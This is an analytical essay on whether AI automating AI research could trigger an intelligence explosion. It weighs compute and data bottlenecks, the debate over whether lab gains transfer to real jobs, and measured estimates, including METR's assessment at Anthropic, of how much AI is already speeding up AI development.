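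This doesn't work if experiments have to grow along with the best models. Better algorithms improve the largest training runs as much as they improve the experiments, so the number of experiments that can be run near the frontier stays the same. The price of running a model may also fall faster than the compute needed to train one. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, partly because of better hardware. The compute needed to train such a model has fallen only about threefold a year, on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. If this continued, the number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the number of experiments, and with σ below 1 the number of experiments would limit how fast research progressed.

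Davidson replies that experiments near the frontier have already become scarcer. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This counts against the idea that progress requires a fixed number of very large experiments. But companies also hired many more researchers in those years, and some of the progress may have depended on the growth of training itself. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs and small ones in little runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case:

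capability = min(A, T) · T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until the company gets more compute.

Companies might also learn what they need from much smaller experiments. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and Davidson expects them to need an ever smaller fraction of their compute for each test. If a company could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises output only once. The experiments would have to keep shrinking for the effect to continue.

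Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides some evidence that the experiments behind new algorithms have been shrinking relative to the training runs of leading models. He estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations, all of them used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For innovations that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, while the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. The experiments still grew in absolute terms, so a company with a fixed supply of compute could have run only half as many each year as the year before. With a fixed supply, however, the largest training runs would also stop growing, and the experiments might then stop growing too.

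Better judgement would also save compute. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. An agent that knew in advance which changes would work could have used about a thirty-fifth of the compute, but no less, because each successful change still needed one trial. Chan and colleagues cite research in which models were sometimes better than experts at predicting which ideas would succeed.

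AI can also make existing chips do more. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several of the company's recent savings in inference. These savings let a fixed supply of chips support more research. But a large improvement to one program can be a small improvement overall. For example, AlphaEvolve made one piece of Gemini's training code 23 percent faster, which reduced total training time by only 1 percent.

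None of this accounts for how good the researchers are. Davidson reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. With equal weights and the same compute, a sixfold speedup is possible only if σ is above 0.72. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but the elasticities from other industries describe the effect of adding workers rather than the effect of having cleverer ones.

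Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values would cap the speed of progress at a level he finds implausibly low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely make progress more than ten times as fast as now, and probably more than 30 times. This is an informed intuition about the question in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a lower cap. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that AI could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year without new hardware.

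In this range, according to Davidson, compute would make little difference in the early stages. That is true for a tenfold increase in labour, which multiplies output by 2.8 at σ = 0.83 and by 3.2 at σ = 1. But going from 3,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers, an increase of more than 6,000-fold, would multiply output by about 14 at σ = 0.83 and by about 80 at σ = 1. A company that could suddenly run so many capable researchers would pass through the early stages almost at once.

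### How companies divide their chips

Companies already spend most of their research compute on something other than the models they release. The rest goes to experiments, to generating training data and to models that never come out. Denain and Wu found this pattern at three companies:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
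| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares have wide margins of error. They also overstate how much computation goes into experiments, because chips are idle more often between short trials than during a long training run. For Anthropic, Epoch AI gives only a broader figure from press reports, about $4.1 billion for training out of roughly $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025.

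Much less is known about how much compute goes to running AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of compute used to run the company's coding models grew 100-fold in the six months after January 2026, so it can't have been above 1 percent that January. OpenAI says that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human one. At that ratio, it was running a tiny fraction of the millions of AI researchers its chips could support.

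How this division changes as AI researchers get cheaper could itself be evidence about σ. Suppose AI does all the research, the two weights are equal, and a company divides a fixed supply of compute between thinking and experiments to get the most progress. If AI researchers become a times cheaper to run, the best division is

compute for thinking / compute for experiments = a^(σ−1)

The company starts by splitting its compute equally between thinking and experiments. If AI researchers come to need 100 times less compute and σ is 0.5, it should reduce the share for thinking to 9 percent, because a few chips now supply all the thought its experiments can use. If σ is 1, it should keep the equal split. If σ is 2, it should devote 99 percent to thinking.

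The rapid rise at OpenAI looks more like the last case, but it is poor evidence for a high σ, because the models had also become able to do work they couldn't do before, and any company that adopts a useful new tool will spend more on it at first. The share would be more informative once agents are a normal part of research. A complete model would also need to include training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which examines when AI labour can replace human labour, leaves the division of compute among all its uses to future research.

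OpenAI seems to be short of compute, which it calls a limiting factor that may become more important as other obstacles disappear. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to one kind of training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models quickly made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting, though perhaps less valuable ones. OpenAI also reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August. But its supply of compute had grown a great deal as well, so the record doesn't show that agents enabled researchers to do more with the same chips.

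### A large and growing supply

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has pointed out that automated AI research would depend on compute that is already large and still growing. Holding compute fixed is useful for finding out what software could achieve by itself, but it isn't a forecast. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show how quickly the supply has grown:

| End of year | Electrical power | Equivalent number of H100 chips |
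|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 |

This is a 17-fold increase in two years. OpenAI has also committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, according to Epoch AI.

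Growth on this scale makes a ceiling less restrictive. If σ is 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research output while compute is fixed, but the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. A fourfold increase in compute would raise it to eight times today's output. Brundage's point is therefore a good answer to anyone who expects a chip shortage to halt automated research.

Growth in the supply of compute is a weaker argument for acceleration, because AI progress already depends on it. If the return to research is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, research effort has to triple every year just to keep efficiency tripling. The world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if compute were the limit, its growth would do little more than maintain the current pace. And if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, more compute doesn't allow more experiments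 when those runs grow just as fast.

The leading companies have increased their compute faster than the total supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading companies together probably used less than half. If the five had 40 percent and all grew at OpenAI's 2025 rate, they would need the entire supply in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip manufacturers expanded the supply.

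Power could become a limit on a similar timescale. If OpenAI's demand kept tripling every year, it would grow from 1.9 gigawatts to 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, enough to supply about 40 million average American homes. Local opposition also makes data centres harder to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years, more than OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026.

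Money seems less likely to run out first. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although Anthropic is only one company, and its fast growth may not be typical. The largest companies are planning data centres and equipment that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits.

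Training runs may also stop getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs to reach nine months by around 2027. Runs longer than nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and algorithms. To keep increasing training compute at the same rate, companies would have to put more chips into each run, leaving fewer for experiments unless the total supply grew faster.

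## Would improvement inside a lab carry over to real work?

Even if a company had enough chips to let AI improve AI for years, its models might become excellent at AI research but not much better at other jobs. Some researchers expect the new abilities to reach the rest of the economy within months. Others think it would take many years, because most jobs can't be learned inside a data centre.

### The feedback argument

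Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the case for a slow spread. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in five steps:

1. Models, like people, get good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs.
3. Learning more from each example wouldn't help, because for most jobs the relevant data don't exist.
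4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because nobody inside the lab could tell whether a simulated job resembled the real one.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

If Reed is right, a lab that worked in isolation would improve its models only against its own tests. The models would approach superintelligence in their test scores but not in their usefulness, which is why the title refers to Goodhart's law.

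One of Reed's examples is running a restaurant. Reviews, recipes and management guides are plentiful, but almost no text about restaurants records a manager's decisions together with their results. A manager who raises prices or changes the menu learns over the following weeks whether diners come back. Reed compares training on descriptions of a job to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code in a public repository is the work itself. AI companies also write software constantly, so they get feedback on it from their own work.

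Evidence on current models mostly supports the first step. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved where the other got worse. In the model they examined more closely, training also reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Training on mathematics may remove approaches that other tasks need.

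Skills spread between related digital tasks. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that practised predicting how a computer's command line responds also got 5 to 12 points better at predicting the results of searches, software changes and other tool use. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, describes strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text models first learn from, but very little in areas that text rarely covers, such as abstract logic. Restaurant management is much further from programming than any of these.

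Reed's third step is the weakest. The data needed to learn a job don't have to exist while the lab is doing its research. The lab could first develop a much better learner and then deploy it in restaurants, where it might pick up the job as fast as a new manager does. Reed considers this objection but doubts that researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a realistic set of problems to try it on. His argument therefore depends on whether learning methods developed on a lab's problems also work elsewhere.

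### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on this possibility. It predicts that AI will match people at AI research, then improve rapidly on a roughly fixed supply of chips, and only then learn most other jobs. It concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating.

With current methods, AI companies would need millions of worked examples to train AI for each occupation. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent an AI that needs no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, this AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. For restaurant managers, however, each recording would cover only four months at a restaurant. The recordings would show thousands of ways to handle a busy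 evening but little about decisions whose results take a year to appear.

**Growth in training data.** AI has improved partly by training on more and more text, and the supply of text can't keep growing at the same rate. Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This is a good answer to the concern about quantity, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may have come from better data.

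Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment meant to separate the effect of better training recipes from that of better text. It combined publicly known recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. Better text cut the compute needed for a given performance 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Using both cut it about 15-fold, so the two gains partly overlap. That combined gain equals 3.9 doublings, of which better recipes alone would have supplied 1.9.

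If half of the past doublings in efficiency depended on finding and filtering human text, and that source ran out, the return to research would fall by half. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues would drop from 1 to 0.5, and the highest estimate in their list would drop from 2.1 to about 1, the borderline for acceleration.

Forethought agrees that improving data will get harder once it has to be better than anything human experts can produce, but expects this to lengthen every step by the same proportion. For example, if AI would otherwise take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more to become superintelligent, the steps would instead take six months and one and a half. The second step would still be much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole intelligence explosion.

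This works if producing new data increases the resources needed for each improvement by a constant proportion. It doesn't work if past gains came from a stock of human text that AI can't replace at the same rate, because then the return to research was always lower than it appeared. Forethought accepts the same reasoning for algorithms that only help with more training compute, which it says could halve the return and might prevent an explosion. The experiment used tiny models and fairly easy tests, so it can't settle the matter, and larger models may depend less on careful filtering. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Dwarkesh Podcast cites, notes that automated researchers could try out filtering methods just as they try out algorithms, so progress on data might speed up too.

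**New techniques have little training data.** Current models understand the transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. When AI invents something equally important, no such material will exist yet, so AI might be worse at AI research after the discovery than before. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects AI to deal with it by writing its own examples or by learning from fewer.

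A harder problem, raised in a reader's comment on Forethought's newsletter, is that research judgement has to keep up with a moving field, where examples of the newest ideas are always scarce. An explosion might therefore need AI that learns as efficiently as a person before it could begin, whereas Forethought expects the explosion to produce such AI. Forethought thinks AI could at first compensate by working quickly, in large numbers and with constant checking, while people do the parts with little data. If the reader is right, the inefficient learning that keeps AI from running a restaurant also limits how far it can improve itself.

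### Learning from fewer examples

Most of Forethought's reply depends on this more efficient learner, and current AI is very far from it. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Forethought puts the gap at a similar 100,000-fold to a million-fold. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if the 16 years before that count as practice, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

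Larger models learn more from each example, but Patel shows that size alone can't close the gap. Researchers describe a model's prediction error with a formula of this kind:

error = E + a / N^p + b / D^q

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model could avoid. The other letters are constants. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla, estimated p at about 0.34 and q at about 0.28. When a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data, the size term is q/p, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. That would reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

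Better training methods also help. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how little data a model could use if compute were unlimited. They estimate that repeating the data, using larger models and combining several of them could match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. In a separate test on mathematical text, the saving was 17.5-fold. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven successive 5.17-fold gains, and further gains may be harder to get. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that repeated or paraphrased text becomes less useful as more of it accumulates.

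Forethought doesn't rely on this kind of training alone, and is unsure that the training will reach human efficiency. It puts more hope in models that learn while they work, as they already do to some extent from the text in front of them, and in models that train on practice material AI makes from a few real examples. It also expects automated researchers to search for entirely new approaches. Humans learn efficiently, which shows that it is possible, but not how long it would take to discover a way for AI to do it. The argument that this would take months instead of decades depends on the explosion already being under way.

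Some jobs may not need an efficient learner. A company has to train a model on a common task only once and can then use it in billions of sessions, so Patel thinks even extremely wasteful training can be worth the money. This argument applies better to routine accounting, which is similar from firm to firm, than to running a restaurant with its own regulars, suppliers and staff.

### Do learning methods work outside the lab?

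Forethought distinguishes what a model has learned from the method used to train it. A network that DeepMind's AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go, but the same method can train another network that does. The transformer was designed for language and now also handles images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters, and it also works for physics.

These examples only partly answer Reed's doubt. A method can transfer to a new field and still need feedback from that field. Go provides this feedback after every game. In restaurants, the method would also have to work with little data and late results.

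Google DeepMind tested this more directly with DiscoRL, a system that used machine search to find the rule by which agents learn from rewards. DeepMind developed the rule on 57 Atari games, then applied it unchanged to two collections of games that the search had not used. The rule outperformed or was competitive with the best human-designed methods on several difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that AI can discover learning methods that carry over, though only from one kind of video game to another.

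All those games were designed by people, so they don't show that a lab could invent its own problem set. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) replaced them with 16 environments generated by randomly configured neural networks. It is still unclear whether a rule discovered this way can compete.

Language models can also get better at learning. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems. It then made better use of feedback on programming, although its first attempts were no better than before. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training a model to study from mathematics textbooks added 1.7 points on a test of finding information and 2.3 on a test of applying new material, but made it worse at carrying out procedures. Learning skills seem to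 carry over to some extent between text-based tasks, but neither experiment tested other kinds of work.

### What would AI have to learn in a restaurant?

Suppose 30 percent of a restaurant's new diners come back, and a manager wants to know whether a different menu would raise that to 33 percent. A standard trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference needs about 3,750 diners for each menu. A restaurant with 1,000 new diners a month would take seven and a half months to serve all 7,500. A chain of 100 similar restaurants could serve them in a few days, then would have to wait several weeks to see who returned.

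A better learner could choose more promising menus to test, but it couldn't get a reliable answer from 50 diners, because the uncertainty comes from the diners' behaviour. Human managers run restaurants despite the same uncertainty. This explains some of the disagreement between Reed and Forethought. Reed is mainly arguing about superintelligence in every field, and an AI that managed restaurants far better than any person might need a great deal of new evidence. Forethought forecasts that AI will automate most work, which only requires it to do about as well as people who learned from a few years on the job.

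An AI company could get much of the missing feedback from a chain's tills, booking system and staff rotas. It could have an agent advise managers at some branches, compare the results with other branches, and give the agent more control as it improved. But a bad decision would lose real customers, so the agent couldn't fail as freely as it does in training. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that sceptics see the same problem in self-driving cars, where safety limited how fast developers could learn from each version. Learning from late feedback also takes a lot of compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that even in ordinary reinforcement learning, models learn 1,000 to a million times less information per hour of training than from predicting text.

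The chain might also refuse to share its records, since an AI trained on them could help its competitors. Forethought suggests paying the chain more than the records are worth to it, or promising that the resulting AI will work for nobody else. In its example of how payment could fail, three companies in the sandwich industry sell bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three share their data, the industry earns $9. If only two do, it earns $5, but the third company controls the last scarce ingredient and takes $4 of that. When all three share, at least one gets no more than $3, so that company would earn more by staying out.

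Forethought expects competition to overcome most such refusals, because once one company automates, its rivals will have to follow. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, the first attempt to learn from the recordings would fail, and that such delays could stretch the process over several years. Both timelines are guesses, but only Forethought's depends on the more efficient learner already existing.

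### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert (*Lossy self-improvement*, 2026) thinks progress would slow inside the lab, before it had to carry over to real work. He accepts that AI will become central to AI research and make it much faster for a while, but he expects friction to keep the long-run trend closer to linear than exponential.

One source of friction is that agents can automate only research that is too narrow. They are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts text, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together, so that a gain in one skill doesn't damage another. According to Lambert, over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model has to stay good at everything else. This fits well with the results of PostTrainBench,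 where agents could beat a developer's own version on a single skill but stayed well behind on average.

Lambert also expects complexity to slow progress, an idea he takes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. As a system gets more complicated, each improvement has to fit with more existing parts. Adding agents helps less and less, because they repeat one another's work and some steps can't be divided among them. If a fifth of a project has to be done in sequence, even a thousand agents will finish it less than five times as fast as one.

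Readers of Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, asked whether the friction is permanent. Models might get better at dividing up research, and people might turn more of it into tasks that are easy to check. In March 2026, before the autumn's proofs, Lambert doubted that models would make the novel discoveries needed for new kinds of AI. The proofs weaken that doubt but not his point about balancing many measures, because a proof is judged by only one standard.

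Three observations would count against him:

- Agents post-train a general assistant that users prefer to the developer's own version, and it also holds up on tests the agents never saw.
- Progress keeps rising roughly in proportion to the number of agents, with no extra people to direct them.
- Agents develop a new way of training models, as important as the one behind reasoning models, while people do little more than approve the compute.

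Faster progress on a single benchmark would not count, since Lambert already expects it.

### Three ways it could turn out

Progress might stay within AI research and closely related work, reach other jobs after a delay, or be general from the start. AI research would speed up in all three cases, so we can't tell which is happening from results inside the labs. We would have to look at jobs for which developers have not yet collected data.

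| Outcome | A new job, before any data from it | The same job, once data arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Confined to AI research | Newer models do hardly any better | Each generation needs about as many examples as the last |
| Spreads after a delay | Newer models do hardly any better | Each generation needs far fewer examples |
| General | Newer models do much better | The examples add little |

AI companies still buy training material for specific tasks, which is evidence that progress so far has not been general. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Reed reports that Mechanize, which sells training environments, says each one takes an engineer about a week to build and corrects a single weakness in a leading model. Companies would have little reason to pay for such specific material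 if ability in AI research already carried over to banking.

It is harder to tell whether improvement in the lab spreads to real work late or not at all, because both look the same until somebody collects the data. A restaurant chain that had never shared its records could run a fair test by giving each new model the same 100 hours of recordings from some branches, asking it to manage other branches under supervision, and comparing it with trainee managers who had seen the same material. If each generation of models needed less help than the last, the delay would be getting shorter. If the models improved only when the chain supplied more recordings, Reed would be right that AI has to learn each trade by working in it.

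## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

The strength of the feedback depends on how much more research people get done with AI's help, which outsiders can't observe directly. Anthropic has published several figures about its own staff. In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speedup is due to AI.

### Eight times as much code

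Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

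The 80 percent figure is the share of code Claude wrote, which doesn't tell us how much time engineers saved. Suppose they used to spend 40 percent of their time writing code, and Claude now does four fifths of that writing instantly. Work that took 100 hours would take 68, making the engineers about 1.5 times as fast, or somewhat less after counting the time they spend on review. But the figure also leaves out help that produces hardly any code, such as when Claude took two hours to trace tens of thousands of crashed training jobs to one debugging setting.

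Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but presumably worth less than four years of the work engineers normally choose to do.

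Even so, Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold increase says a good deal about productivity. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, Kwa (2026) finds, all the standard economic models he considers imply that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. A simple model shows how such a result can arise. Let research output be

output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

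where a is the weight of code. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^a. That is 1.5 if code has a weight of one fifth, 2 if it has a third, and 2.8 if it has half. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. The condition about quality may hold by now, since many people at Anthropic think Claude's code has caught up with their own, but Claude might still need more lines to do the same job.

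The fourfold estimate relies on people's impressions. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A new trial would be harder to run, because METR (2026) found that it couldn't reliably time developers who use several agents at once. People may also count work that is faster but not more valuable. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked about particular dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027.

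Anthropic's question could also have made the gain look too small, since it covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway. But a company whose staff write code four times as fast is not necessarily four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, explains that a fourfold speed-up would mean AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt considered a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

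### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic on the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models.

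Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
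|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about task difficulty. The index has to estimate task difficulty from the same results it uses to rate the models. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR assumed, a model that solves them has improved by more than the index shows. Different assumptions produce the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. So the benchmark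 scores alone can't rule out that Anthropic has hardly sped up.

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and therefore the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would not mean the acceleration is overstated.

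The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, which METR dated by when most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old pace. With the newer internal models included, that explanation no longer works, and the estimate rises from roughly 1.7 times, Anthropic's figure for its public models, to 1.9. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, and Kinniment and colleagues report the same problem with METR's own tests.

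### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the increase. This estimate is subjective and very uncertain. At 80 percent, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

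Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause of the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the speed-up therefore comes from people who use AI to test their ideas, and they hand over much less agency than in Good's picture of machines designing machines.

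Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, and it wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

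Access to the evidence would not have settled everything, because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR also had some reasons to be lenient. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, but it published the criticism anyway, and its estimate was close to Anthropic's own.

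*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If true, this finding may matter more than the current pace, but it depends heavily on material that Anthropic removed.

### Cotra's inference

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

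Her first step is to separate algorithms from training compute. Overall capability depends on both, and only algorithms have improved faster than before. Better algorithms therefore have to make up for training compute that is still growing at its old rate. If algorithms used to provide a share s of all progress, and overall progress is now m times as fast, then

speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + (m − 1) / s

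With m = 2, this gives 3 if algorithms used to provide half of all progress, and 2.5 if they provided two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next she treats researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, research output is the square root of labour times compute. With no extra compute, AI would therefore have to speed up researchers by a factor of 4 to double research output, and by a factor of 9 to triple it.

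Cotra's last step raises this to about 10. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate with one another. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

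The last step could be much larger than Cotra's estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort had to triple every year to sustain the old pace of algorithmic progress. Sustaining 2.5 times that pace would require effort to grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or almost 16, every year. The table shows how the required speed-up would grow if compute stayed on its old path and all the extra effort came from faster researchers.

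| Time at 2.5 times the old pace | Research output, compared with the old path | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Just starting | 2.5× | 6× |
| 3 months | 3.8× | 14× |
| 6 months | 5.7× | 32× |

After six months, the requirement is far above even the staff's own estimate. Either the acceleration due to AI is recent or smaller than it looks, or something besides faster researchers has contributed, such as extra compute for experiments. METR's view that other factors played a large part in late 2025 fits the first possibility.

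### What if compute is harder to replace?

Cotra's calculation assumes that σ, the measure of how easily labour can replace compute, is 1. If σ is lower, researchers need a larger speed-up to have the same effect, and some increases in output become impossible. The next table shows how much researchers would have to speed up to double or triple research output. It uses the production function from the discussion of compute, with equal weights, and leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

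| σ | To double output, compute on its old path | To triple output, compute on its old path | To double output, with twice that compute | To triple output, with twice that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 2× | 6× |
| 0.83 | 4.5× | 12× | 2× | 4.7× |
| 1 | 4× | 9× | 2× | 4.5× |
| 2 | 3.3× | 6.1× | 2× | 4.2× |

The earlier trend already includes growth in compute, because companies were adding chips quickly before AI sped anything up. That growth helped sustain the pace at the time, so compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

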